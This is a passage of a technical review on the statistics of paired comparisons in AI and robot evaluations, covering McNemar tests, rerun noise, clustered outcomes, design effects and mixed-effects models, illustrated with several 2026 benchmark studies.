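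The robot attempted each episode once unperturbed and once under each of twelve perturbations: dimmer light, a turned camera, a displaced starting position and blurred images, at three levels each. It passed 59 of the 80 unperturbed episodes. A tracker recorded which of the chore's two or three milestones, such as turning on the water, the robot reached. The table gives all four transition cells and the exact McNemar p-values calculated from them. The last column gives the number of pass-to-fail episodes in which the robot failed before the first milestone.

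| Perturbation | Pass to pass | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Fail to fail | Exact p | Before first milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80% | 52 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 1.00 | 0 of 7 |
| Light at 60% | 54 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.77 | 2 of 5 |
| Light at 40% | 49 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 0.81 | 5 of 10 |
| Camera, up to 2° | 55 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 |
| Camera, up to 6° | 38 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 0.0059 | 4 of 21 |
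| Camera, up to 10° | 41 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 0.043 | 5 of 18 |
| Position, weak | 45 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 0.29 | 2 of 14 |
| Position, medium | 40 | 19 | 7 | 14 | 0.029 | 6 of 19 |
| Position, strong | 35 | 24 | 3 | 18 | 0.00005 | 8 of 24 |
| Blur, weak | 37 | 22 | 7 | 14 | 0.0081 | 8 of 22 |
| Blur, medium | 15 | 44 | 3 | 18 | below 0.000001 | 26 of 44 |
| Blur, strong | 0 | 59 | 0 | 21 | below 0.000001 | 59 of 59 |

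Seven of the twelve p-values are below 0.05, and the paper's bootstrap intervals exclude zero for the same seven conditions. After a Holm correction for twelve tests, only the strongest displacement and the two stronger blurs remain significant. Mid-p tests would add the 6° camera turn and the weakest blur.

The stage counts support much less. Wang and colleagues highlight the 6° camera turn and the weakest blur, which had the same overall loss of 18.8 points. Of the new failures, 19.0% (4 of 21) came before the first milestone under the camera turn, compared with 36.4% (8 of 22) under the blur. If the 12 early failures were divided at random between the two groups, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.31 (Fisher's exact test). The groups may also contain different mixes of chores, whose first milestones differ in difficulty.

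The 95% intervals for the smallest cells are wide. One early failure out of four is compatible with a true share of 5% to 70%, two out of five with 12% to 77%, and none out of seven with 0% to 35%. The paper also splits the stages by chore, which spreads 247 pass-to-fail events over 48 combinations of chore and condition, or about five each, before they are divided by stage.

The stage-level result is secure for the strongest blur, where all 59 new failures came before the first milestone (interval 94% to 100%). The increase in that share from 36% at the weakest blur to 59% at the medium blur is less certain (p ≈ 0.12).

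### The smallest count that can be significant

If all d discordant pairs go in the same direction, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^d. Five pairs give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so an experiment with fewer than six discordant pairs cannot reach significance at the 5% level. (The mid-p version needs five.) If some pairs go the other way, the net change has to be larger:

| Discordant pairs | Least uneven significant split | Exact p | Difference on 60 tasks |
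|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 10.0 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 13.3 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 16.7 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 0.043 | 20.0 points |

A net change of fewer than six tasks is therefore never significant, however many tasks the benchmark has, so the totals alone are enough to rule out some claims. Wang and colleagues conclude that a stronger perturbation does not always do more damage, because the robot passed 44 episodes with the 6° camera turn and 48 with the 10° turn. A difference of four episodes cannot have a p-value below 0.125.

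*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applied the six-pair rule to a completed experiment. The study tested six controllers, programs that request extra answers from a language model and may use them to replace its first answer. The model attempted 60 arithmetic problems and 60 tasks in a text-based house called MiniHouse, once alone and once with each controller. With 60 tasks, six pairs equal 10 percentage points. Sethi calculates that a controller with a true gain of 10 points would reach significance 56% of the time, and one with a gain of 5 points 8% of the time. These figures assume that every change is a gain, so rerun noise would lower them. A gain must be about 13 points to have an 80% chance of detection.

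Sethi calls smaller effects unreachable, which is slightly too strong. A true gain of 5 points can reach significance by chance, but the estimate would then be at least double the true gain.

The number of baseline failures also limits how many outcomes a controller can change if it only replaces wrong answers. On the arithmetic problems, the model made four errors, so even a perfect controller would have produced a split of 4 to 0, with p = 0.125. On MiniHouse, the model failed eight tasks, and the best controller fixed four and broke none, which again gives p = 0.125. An evaluator can count the baseline failures before starting the perturbed runs. For a harmful perturbation, the limit is the number of baseline passes.

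Sethi also recorded how often the controllers intervened. Three of them could replace the first answer after a check, but on the arithmetic problems none did so in 60 decisions each. All three still scored one problem higher than the model alone. The extra problem was the same for all three, and it was the only one on which identical requests at temperature 0 had produced different answers. An evaluator who tests a faulty tool can make a similar check by counting the runs in which the agent called the tool.

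### Forty-eight cells of eight clips

Correcting for tests across many cells raises the minimum count further. For any result to be significant, at least one cell needs nine pairs that all change in the same direction if there are twelve tests, or eleven if there are 48.

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had 48 cells with seven or eight pairs each. They added six kinds of defect, such as noise or clipped peaks, to recordings of phone conversations. An audio model and three human raters then scored the recordings on eight qualities. A judge counted as detecting a defect if its score fell by at least one point, and the humans' score was their average rating. The study compares two judges of the same clip rather than two conditions for an agent, but the paired analysis is the same.

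Confidence intervals flagged seven cells, and exact McNemar tests confirmed two of them. In both, the humans detected the defect in all eight clips and the model in none. In the other five, the discordant clips also all went one way, three at 5 to 0 and two at 4 to 0, but there were too few to reach significance. The two 8-to-0 splits have p = 0.0078, far above the 0.001 that a correction for 48 tests would require, and no result in this design could have survived that correction. The 41 unflagged cells are equally weak evidence that the judges agree, as Sayyad and colleagues acknowledge.

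### Failures among tasks that passed at baseline

Evaluators often report the share of previously solved tasks that fail under a perturbation. This share is misleading when an agent can pass and fail the same task on different runs, because some tasks passed at baseline by luck.

Suppose an agent has a success probability of 0.9 on 50 tasks and 0.5 on another 50, and the perturbation does nothing. On average the baseline run passes 45 tasks of the first kind and 25 of the second. In the perturbed run, 4.5 of those 45 and 12.5 of those 25 fail. The perturbation appears to have broken 17 of 70 solved tasks, or 24%. It also appears to have repaired 17 of the 30 unsolved ones, or 57%. In general:

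apparent breakage with no effect = rerun disagreement rate / (2 × baseline pass rate)

In the example this is 0.34/(2 × 0.7) = 24%. Stricter selection reduces the error but does not remove it. Among tasks that passed three baseline runs in a row, 16% would still fail the next.

The remedy is to select tasks with one baseline run and measure the effect against another. In the example, a fresh baseline run also fails about 17 of the 70 selected tasks. If the perturbed run failed 27, the estimated breakage would be (27 − 17)/70, or 14%, instead of 39%. Several fresh baseline runs make the comparison more precise. An evaluator who has already reported the breakage rate can add a *rerun control* by running the baseline again and reporting how many of the solved tasks now fail. The paired difference over all tasks avoids the problem because it includes apparent repairs as well as apparent breakage.

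Wang and colleagues base their stage analysis on pass-to-fail episodes, which they call "perturbation-induced failures". They caution against taking fail-to-pass episodes as evidence that a perturbation helps, but the same caution applies to the failures. Across the three light levels and the weakest camera turn, there were 26 pass-to-fail episodes and 25 fail-to-pass ones, roughly what a harmless change would produce. The stages at which those 26 episodes failed are therefore weak evidence of how dim light affects the policy.

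Both runs of an episode used the same random seed, and the robot repeated its actions exactly when nothing was changed, so the perturbation caused each flip. But a new seed might have flipped the same episode without a perturbation. Baseline runs with new seeds would show how often that happens and at which milestones those attempts fail.

An evaluator's choice of tasks can also introduce selection bias. Wang and colleagues screened 16 chores and kept the four that the robot passed at least 12 times in 20. Those four passed 59 of 80 screening runs, the same total as the baseline, so the baseline may consist of the screening runs. That would inflate every measured loss. For example, a chore with a success probability of 0.55 has about a 41% chance of passing the screen. When it passes, its average screening score is 66%, so its score would drop by about 11 points on average in fresh runs even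 if nothing changed. The tiny losses under dimmer light suggest that any inflation was small, though those runs used the same seeds as the baseline.

The audio study has a similar weakness. Sayyad and colleagues added defects to recordings with high baseline quality and looked for lower scores. The model ran at temperature 1, so some of its scores would probably have fallen without any defect. Scoring the unaltered recordings a second time would measure how many.

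### Intervals for sparse tables

The standard interval (±1.96 standard errors) works poorly with little data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a single score contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. For paired comparisons in small samples, coverage fell well short of 95% for the standard and bootstrap intervals but came close for Bayesian intervals. The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because they drew the true scores from the distribution it assumed. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally remained at least as good as the standard interval's.

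They avoid naming a sample size above which the standard interval is safe. For a paired difference, the number of discordant pairs matters more than the number of tasks. If the outcome flips on none of 500 tasks, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has zero width, no matter how uncertain the effect is. Sethi handles this case with an upper bound on the flip rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n independent tasks. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, the outcome flipped on none of 26 distinct household tasks, so the bound was 10.9%.

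Better intervals start from the *Wilson interval* for a single pass rate. It contains every true rate that the observed rate does not contradict, with the variance calculated from the supposed true rate instead of the observed one. It therefore never shrinks to a point or extends beyond 0% or 100%. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, combined two such intervals for paired data. Let r₀ and r₁ be the observed pass rates at baseline and under the perturbation, with Wilson limits l₀ to u₀ and l₁ to u₁, and let φ be the correlation between the two outcomes across tasks:

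lower limit = (r₁ − r₀) − √[(r₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(r₁ − l₁)(u₀ − r₀) + (u₀ − r₀)²]

upper limit = (r₁ − r₀) + √[(u₁ − r₁)² − 2φ(u₁ − r₁)(r₀ − l₀) + (r₀ − l₀)²]

A positive correlation narrows the interval, as expected with pairing. *Paired contrasts*, the guide to the statistics package ratesci, recommends Newcombe's correction, which reduces φ in small samples.

*Tango's score interval* applies Wilson's idea directly to the paired difference. It contains every difference that a score test does not reject. For a difference of zero, that test is the McNemar chi-square test without a continuity correction, so the interval excludes zero exactly when McNemar's test is significant. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) reports that Tango recommended this interval for large differences and Newcombe's intervals for small ones. In that paper's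 example, the coverage of Tango's interval could fall as low as 84%.

A Bayesian alternative treats the four transition cells as unknown shares that add up to one. The simplest prior, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), makes every combination of shares equally likely and has the same effect as adding one imaginary task to each cell. The evaluator draws many sets of shares from the updated distribution and, in each set, subtracts the pass-to-fail share from the fail-to-pass share. This takes only a few lines of code. Bowyer and colleagues use this prior for a table of true and false positives and negatives, but they use a more elaborate model for paired comparisons.

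The best MiniHouse controller, for example, passed 52 of the 60 tasks both times and failed four both times. Four tasks went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail, so its pass rate rose by 6.7 percentage points.

| Method | 95% interval (points) | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard interval | 0.4 to 13.0 | Yes |
| Bootstrap over tasks | 1.7 to 13.3 | Yes |
| Tango score | 0.2 to 15.9 | Yes |
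| Newcombe, corrected | −0.9 to 15.8 | No |
| Dirichlet prior | −0.4 to 14.4 | No |

The exact test gives p = 0.125 for the same data. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because no task got worse, so no resample can show a loss. A resample shows no gain only if it includes none of the four improved tasks. The probability of that is (56/60)^60, or 1.6%, which is below the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. With 60 tasks, a bootstrap interval can therefore exclude zero after four changes in the same direction, while the exact test needs six.

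The conflict in the audio study also comes from comparing an approximate interval with an exact test. Sayyad and colleagues attribute it to their use of Newcombe's formula for independent groups, which ignores the pairing. But the paired formula gives the same interval in all seven flagged cells, because one judge detected no defects in each and the correlation is then zero by convention. With eight clips, the exact test is safer to rely on.

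With 60 tasks, the Newcombe and Dirichlet intervals are both reasonable. The Dirichlet prior is a problem in smaller samples because its mean flip rate is one half. With eight real tasks, the four imaginary tasks the prior adds make up a third of the data. For splits this small, the four cell counts are more informative than any interval, and evaluators should always report them.

### Merging cells and fixing the main comparison in advance

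Merging cells raises the counts but changes the question. In the audio study, the model's scores for natural delivery fell on four of the eight clipped recordings, and its scores for audio clarity fell on none. The average human scores fell for clarity on all eight and for delivery on none. An analyst who merged the eight qualities into "any score fell" could test whether clipping lowered each judge's scores, but would miss that it lowered different scores for the model and the humans.

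Merged cells may also share data. Combining the three light levels gives 22 pass-to-fail and 21 fail-to-pass events in 240 pairs, but the pairs come from only 80 episodes, each with one baseline run. As with repeated runs, the evaluator should average within each episode first. Hierarchical models offer a compromise called partial pooling, in which each cell's estimate also draws on data from the other cells.

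Analysts have to choose which cells to test before they see the results. If Wang and colleagues had planned four tests, one for each type of perturbation, the camera result would have had a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.018 at the medium level and 0.087 at the strongest. Either plan would have been defensible, but an analyst who chose the level after seeing the table could get whichever answer they preferred.

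Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out such rules before running any model. Their protocol tests whether language models treat social groups differently, for instance by refusing a request about one group but not the same request about another. It allows significance tests only on the pooled pairs for each type of measurement. It reports results for a single subject area with an interval but no test, and labels any set of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". Under these rules, the robot benchmark's results for single chores, with 20 pairs each, and all 48 audio cells would be descriptive only.

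A threshold based on the number of pairs is still not enough, because 25 pairs with four flips cannot give a significant result either. Alseelawi and Aljumaily deal with this at the planning stage. They first planned 30 pairs for refusals and expected about nine to be discordant. With nine, an exact test would have had 80% power only if about 91% of the discordant pairs went the same way. They raised the number to 50 pairs, which lowers that share to about 84% if 15 are discordant.

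## Pairs that are not independent: tool faults and mutation tests

A McNemar test treats each discordant pair as an independent coin toss. Pairs that share a task, a template or a generated file can all differ in the same direction for a single reason, and the test then overstates the evidence. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports a result with a p-value of 0.00012, 0.016 or 0.25, depending on what the test treats as the independent unit.

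The agents work in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. In each task, the agent reads some files, opens one issue (a ticket describing a problem), writes a report and verifies the result. The test software makes the tools fail in set ways, for example by refusing requests for one or five seconds as a rate limit would. When the agent tries to finish with steps still missing, it may receive a neutral message, which only offers one more turn, or a guided message, which lists the missing steps and ends with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

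Each model has 216 pairs, from nine tasks, two agent frameworks, six settings (five faults and a fault-free control) and two repetitions. GPT-4o mini completed 142 runs with neutral messages and 124 with guided ones. Two pairs succeeded only with guidance and 20 only without it, so the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.00012. All 22 discordant pairs came from the two rate-limit settings. In the 20 pairs where only the guided run failed, the agent received the advice, made no further tool call and reported that the rate limit had stopped it.

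### Repeats of the same condition

Under rate limits, the two repetitions disagreed in 2 of 36 cases with neutral messages and in 14 of 36 with guided ones. The success rates alone predict these counts, so the greater disagreement is not evidence that the guided condition's losses are bad luck. The agent passed 70 of 72 neutral runs (97%) and 52 of 72 guided runs (72%). If it passes each run with probability 0.97, two repetitions disagree about 5% of the time, or in 2 of 36 cases. With a probability of 0.72, they disagree about 40% of the time, or in 14 of 36.

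The flip-rate identity supports this. Mean rerun disagreement across the two conditions is 22%, and the flip rate between them is 22/72, or 31%. The 8-point excess is close to the 6 points that a uniform 25-point drop in success would produce. Reruns of the guided condition disagreed 39% of the time, which is more than the flip rate, so using only those reruns as the baseline would have hidden the effect.

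### Three p-values for one result

The nine tasks belong to three families: publishing private information, overwriting evidence and contaminating a report. Gupta ran sign-flip tests over tasks and over families after collecting the data, and calls them exploratory.

| Independent unit | Number | p | Conclusion applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of runs | 216 | 0.00012 | These nine tasks |
| Task | 9 | 8/512 = 0.016 | Other tasks from these families |
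| Family | 3 | 2/8 = 0.25 | Other families of tasks |

The top row is sound evidence about the nine tasks if the runs are independent. It doesn't show that the advice would hurt on other tasks.

Guidance reduced the number of successes by 10 in one family and by 4 in each of the others. Flipping the signs of these three numbers in every possible way gives eight totals: −18, +18, −10 twice, +10 twice, −2 and +2. Only −18, the observed total, and +18 are that far from zero, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. The p-value would be the same even if guidance had made every run fail. The six-pair rule for single tasks also applies to clusters, because with k clusters that changed, the p-value cannot fall below 2/2^k.

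The p-value of 0.25 is therefore not evidence that the advice is harmless. All three families got worse, and with only three families this test cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

### One module with 64 of 105 discordant pairs

The problem is worse when one generated file decides many outcomes at once. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) studied language models that write software tests. *Mutation testing* measures how good such tests are by introducing small deliberate defects, called mutants, into the code one at a time. The tests *kill* a mutant if they fail when it is present. In the one-shot condition, the model writes a test file once. In the loop condition, after writing the file, the model sees which mutants survived and adds tests against them, for up to four rounds. Each mutant serves as a task.

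| Code module | Mutants | Killed only by the loop's tests | Killed only by one-shot tests | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idna | 187 | 64 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| packaging | 69 | 32 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| graph-guard | 22 | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| rag-guard | 25 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Pooled | 303 | 105 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻³² |

The pooled test assumes that the 303 mutants are independent. But each condition had only one test file per module, and a single good test can kill many mutants. Otterson reports separate tables because mutants cluster by module. The tables show that the loop did better in all four modules and that idna alone doesn't account for the result. They don't correct the p-values, because the test for idna still treats 187 mutants as independent when one pair of test files determined all their outcomes. If the module is the unit of analysis, four changes in the same direction give p = 2/2⁴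 = 0.125.

Repeated drafts show how strong the dependence can be. The model's five separate first drafts for the packaging module killed 29, 32, 35, 36 and 45 of the 69 mutants. If mutants were killed independently, the variance of these totals would be at most 69/4, or about 17. The observed variance is 36, more than twice that limit, although five totals give only a rough estimate. For graph-guard, every counted draft killed 12 mutants, so the strength of the dependence differs between modules.

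The comparison is flawed because each condition began with its own first draft. An unusually good draft in the loop condition would count as a benefit of the loop. In a second experiment, Otterson froze five first drafts per module and ran the loop from each. On average, the loop killed 78% of the mutants that the draft had missed.

An earlier analysis shows how pooling can mislead. It compared the loop with a version in which another company's model wrote the additional tests. The other model's tests killed 217 mutants that the original model's tests missed, and missed none that the original's killed, for a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. All 217 came from two modules. Otterson attributes nearly all of the difference to an output limit that had cut off the original model's longer replies, which the software then rejected. This fault affected two test files, but the pooled analysis treated the 217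 mutants as independent evidence. After the correction, the split was 5 to 0, all in one module, with p = 0.063.

### Pseudo-replication and the design effect

Ecologists use the term *pseudo-replication* for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of the same unit as independent units. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) gives the example of four models run on three tasks and reported as N = 12.

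Treating reruns of the same tasks as independent pairs can make a p-value too small. Kübler and colleagues consider a model that gives the same answers on every run. If a changed version of it fixes four tasks and breaks two, the p-value is 0.69. Pooling ten identical runs gives 40 fixes and 20 breaks, with p ≈ 0.01, although the repeats add no information. Pooling remains valid for a fixed benchmark if each run is a new random draw.

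The design effect, calculated earlier for repeated corrections of the same R scripts, has a short derivation. Take a cluster of m outcomes with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so:

variance of the cluster mean = (variance of one outcome / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

The effective sample size is the number of outcomes divided by the design effect. In Corll's example, with m = 4 and a correlation of 0.5 between models on the same task, the design effect is 2.5, so the 12 results carry about as much information as five independent ones.

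Small correlations within clusters matter when the clusters are large. Karamchandani and colleagues renamed attackers' tools and treated runs with the same renamed tool as one cluster. They had 36 tools with 15 runs each, or 540 runs per condition. If the within-cluster correlation ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the 540 runs would give as much information as 225 independent runs. Adding runs per tool could not raise the effective sample size above the number of clusters divided by ρ, which here is 360.

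For GPT-5-mini, the neutral names raised the attack success rate by 11.7 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 19.1 from resampling whole tools. This implies a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 from the formula for two groups of 540 independent runs. The gap is modest partly because each tool appears under both names, which cancels some of the variation between tools. Leaving out any single tool kept the estimate between 9.9 and 13.0 points, so no one tool produced the effect.

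### Four remedies and how they fail

The simplest remedy is to calculate one paired difference per cluster and analyse those differences with a t-test. This works no matter how strongly the outcomes within a cluster depend on each other. If clusters differ in size, though, the test estimates the effect for the average cluster rather than the average pair. The loop raised the kill rate by 35 points for the average mutant but by 30 points for the average module, because smaller modules gained less on average. The t-test also assumes that the cluster differences are roughly normally distributed, which can't be checked with only three or four clusters.

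Sign flips on the same differences avoid the normal assumption, but their minimum p-value is a serious limit with few clusters.

Two tests extend McNemar's chi-square to clusters. Let d be fixes minus breaks in a cluster, n the number of pairs in that cluster and K the number of clusters. Obuchowski's test, from 1998, and that of Durkalski and colleagues, from 2003, are:

Obuchowski: chi-square = [(K − 1)/K] × (sum of d)² / (sum of d²)

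Durkalski: chi-square = (sum of d/n)² / (sum of (d/n)²)

Obuchowski's and Durkalski's formulas both replace the count of discordant pairs in McNemar's denominator with the observed variation among clusters. Obuchowski's gives every pair the same weight, while Durkalski's gives every cluster the same weight. If each cluster holds a single pair, Durkalski's formula becomes the ordinary McNemar statistic.

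Both tests rely on a chi-square approximation that needs many clusters. Durkalski's statistic can never exceed K, the number of clusters, and must reach 3.84 for significance at the 5% level, so the test cannot reject with three clusters. With four clusters, it can reject too often. If the four are of equal size and have equally large net changes in random directions, all four changes go in the same direction one time in eight. The result is then significant, so the false-positive rate is 12.5%.

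The *cluster bootstrap* draws whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the paired difference each time. With few clusters it underestimates the variation between them, so its intervals are too narrow. In Otterson's experiment with frozen drafts, the bootstrap interval for the 78% kill rate runs from 59% to 94%. A t interval from the same four module averages would run from 45% to above 100%.

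In one case from Gupta's paper, the bootstrap indicated an effect where there was probably none. In an earlier comparison with a Qwen model, guided runs did better in five of the 39 pairs with known outcomes and worse in none, and the bootstrap interval over nine tasks ran from 2.9 to 23.7 points. But none of the 205 saved runs contains a guided or neutral message, so the two conditions were in effect the same. As with the MiniHouse controller, the interval excludes zero because four tasks improved and none got worse. The sign-flip test over tasks gives p = 2/2⁴ = 0.125.

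The bootstrap can also fail in the opposite way, by giving an interval with no width. In one GPT-4.1 comparison, gains and losses cancelled exactly within every task, so every resample gave an estimate of zero.

The limits below apply to clusters of equal size. The last column compares the typical width of a 95% bootstrap interval with that of a t interval computed from the same cluster differences.

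| Clusters | Smallest sign-flip p | Smallest Durkalski p | Bootstrap width relative to t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 70% |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 80% |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 91% |

Applied to the cluster totals of the two studies, the methods disagree widely:

| Method | Tool faults, 3 families | Mutation tests, 4 modules |
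|---|---|---|
| McNemar, ignoring clusters | p = 0.00012 | p = 5 × 10⁻³² |
| Obuchowski | p = 0.20 | p = 0.21 |
| Durkalski | p = 0.12 | p = 0.06 |
| Sign flips over clusters | p = 0.25 | p = 0.125 |
| t-test on cluster differences | p = 0.10 | p = 0.02 |
| 95% t interval (points) | −20 to +4 | +9 to +51 |
| 95% cluster bootstrap (points) | −14 to −6 | +19 to +40 |

An analyst who chose the method after seeing these results could report either conclusion for either study. Correcting for an estimated design effect does not help, because the estimate comes from the same few clusters. For the three task families, comparing the spread of the family totals with the spread expected from independent pairs gives a design effect of about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 69. A hierarchical model with random effects for clusters is limited by the same shortage of data.

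The remaining options are to collect more clusters or to make a narrower claim. Gupta's data support the claim that guidance lowered GPT-4o mini's success on these nine tasks. In the mutation study, claiming that the loop did better needs more care, even for the four modules alone, because the first comparison drew only one test file per module and condition. The five frozen drafts per module are a better basis.

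### A reused perturbation is a cluster

The outcomes of unrelated tasks can still depend on each other if the tasks share a perturbation. For example, one reworded prompt given to every task, or one random seed that sets the tool order for every task, can push all the outcomes in the same direction.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured the consequences in simulated market research. A language model plays shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper reads a customer's message about wanting a product and answers whether they would be interested in buying it too. To compare two messages, the researchers show every shopper several rewordings of each. They created a comparison with no true effect by drawing both sets of rewordings from 50 versions of the same message about sneakers.

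A sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each set and treats the shoppers as independent. Their preferences are correlated, because nearly all of them lean towards whichever set happens to contain more appealing rewordings. With 50 shoppers, the test gave a significant result 50% to 70% of the time for most of the ten models, when the rate should have been at most 5%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each shopper's preference, failed in the same way. A false-positive rate of 60% corresponds to a design effect of about 14, so the 50 shoppers provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. Adding shoppers raises the false-positive rate, because the test becomes more likely to detect a chance difference between the rewordings.

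Helm and Priebe's permutation test uses the rewording as the unit of analysis. For each pair of rewordings, one from each message, it averages the difference in "yes" answers over all shoppers. It then applies a sign-flip test to these averages, using a random sample of sign patterns. With 50 shoppers, its false-positive rate was between 0% and 8% for every model and setting.

The paper's mathematical model gives both messages the same rewording effects, which would cancel in the difference. The sneaker experiment is therefore better evidence for the problem than the proof. Several of the paper's power estimates also use only five rewordings per message, and the exact p-value then cannot fall below 0.0625. Any rejection at the 5% level in those estimates comes from error in the random approximation of the p-value.

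A company that plans to deploy one exact prompt can test that prompt alone, but an evaluator making a claim about a kind of change needs to test several examples of it. When Karamchandani and colleagues gave the tools in another security benchmark three sets of neutral names, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate fell by 2.3, 3.0 and 8.5 points on the same 203 cases.

Gupta's result has this limitation too. The guided message had 21 variants, but the same one appeared in all 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses, so the experiment is close to a test of a single wording. In a later study, a revised recovery policy gave the same model different advice, along with information about which operations had already run. Correct final states rose from 142 to at least 161 out of 192. The added information may explain the gain, and the tasks were different, but the gain still rules out a general conclusion that advice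 harms this model. A test of advice in general would need several wordings and several task families, with enough of each to serve as the independent unit.

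## Hierarchical models: coding agents under changed configuration files

The tests for clustered data reduce each cluster to one number before comparing the conditions. A *hierarchical model* keeps every outcome and estimates how much success varies between tasks, between runs and in response to the perturbation. McMillan (2026) used one in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* to study the files, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that list the conventions a coding agent should follow in a software project.

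The configuration file in this experiment contained an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked each function for the comment. Each session is one run and can produce many pass-or-fail outcomes, one per function. McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the instruction, the number of configuration files, and whether a second file contradicted the instruction. Testing every combination would have taken 120 conditions. Most of the 23 conditions instead changed one or two factors from a reference setup, and a further condition had no configuration file.

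Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of five programming tasks ten times per condition. Smaller experiments with a second codebase and two other models bring the total to 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. Without a configuration file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment.

### Effects, power and null results

The analysis uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 88% has log-odds of 2. McMillan's *mixed-effects logistic model* predicts the log-odds that a function complies by adding an effect for the condition, a level for the task and a level for the session. The condition effect is a *fixed effect*, the same for all tasks. The levels are *random effects*, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions.

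| Factor | Compliance at each level | p-value | Simulated power for a 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 | 70% |
| Position: five places, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 | 99% |
| Files: one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 | 82% |
| Contradiction: absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 | 99% |

None of the four factors or the three combinations of two factors had a significant effect. The session term affects the results. A chi-square test that treats functions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01 for 25 lines against 250, the largest gap in the table, while the mixed model gives 0.16 for the four lengths together.

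McMillan estimated power by simulating many data sets with an effect of known size, refitting the model to each and counting how often the result was significant. With 50 sessions per condition, power for a 15-point shift was at least 98% for every factor. McMillan attributes the lower power for length to its test having three degrees of freedom, but the position test has four degrees of freedom and a power of 99%, so something else must explain the difference.

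The results also don't support the paper's conclusion that the design rules out effects above about 6 points for position and number of files. The paper bases this on 95% intervals that extend 5.9 points on either side of the estimate, but using four files lowered compliance by 6.0 points, so that interval runs from about −12 to 0. The intervals are probably also too narrow, since the formula for independent functions gives almost the same half-width. If two functions from the same session had a correlation of 0.1 after allowing for the task, the design effect would be about 2.5 and the half-width about 9 points.

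McMillan gives positive evidence that length and contradiction have no effect, using *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The values of 0.096 for length and 0.053 for contradiction favor no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1. The alternative hypothesis is a prior distribution of possible effects, and the Bayes factor depends heavily on the width of that prior. Widening it tenfold, from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 5, lowered the Bayes factor for length from about 0.20 to 0.02. These figures imply that a prior limited to effects of around 0.1 in log-odds, or two percentage points, would give a value of about 0.7, which is almost no evidence. The results therefore count against large effects but not small ones. The Bayes factor for length also tests only for a straight-line trend, but compliance rose up to 250 lines and then fell.

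### The model for a paired experiment

For a perturbation with two conditions, coded 0 at baseline and 1 under the perturbation, the full model for one task is:

**log-odds of success = α + u + (β + v) × condition**

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Log-odds of success on a typical task at baseline | 0.4 |
| u | How much easier or harder this task is | +1.0 |
| β | Average effect of the perturbation | −0.5 |
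| v | How far the effect on this task differs from the average | +0.2 |

In the example, the task's log-odds of success are 1.4 at baseline, which is a probability of 80%. The perturbation lowers the log-odds by 0.3, to 1.1, and the probability falls to 75%.

Across tasks, u and v follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ, which the model estimates from the data. Two sets of tasks can have the same average score but very different values of σᵤ. In a NIST example, language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one of word problems about simple tables and the other of logic problems. Scores on the table problems varied more between questions and less between attempts at the same question.

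The model should also estimate the correlation between u and v, because a perturbation may hurt hard tasks more than easy ones. Fixing the correlation at zero forces the log-odds to vary between tasks at least as much under the perturbation as at baseline.

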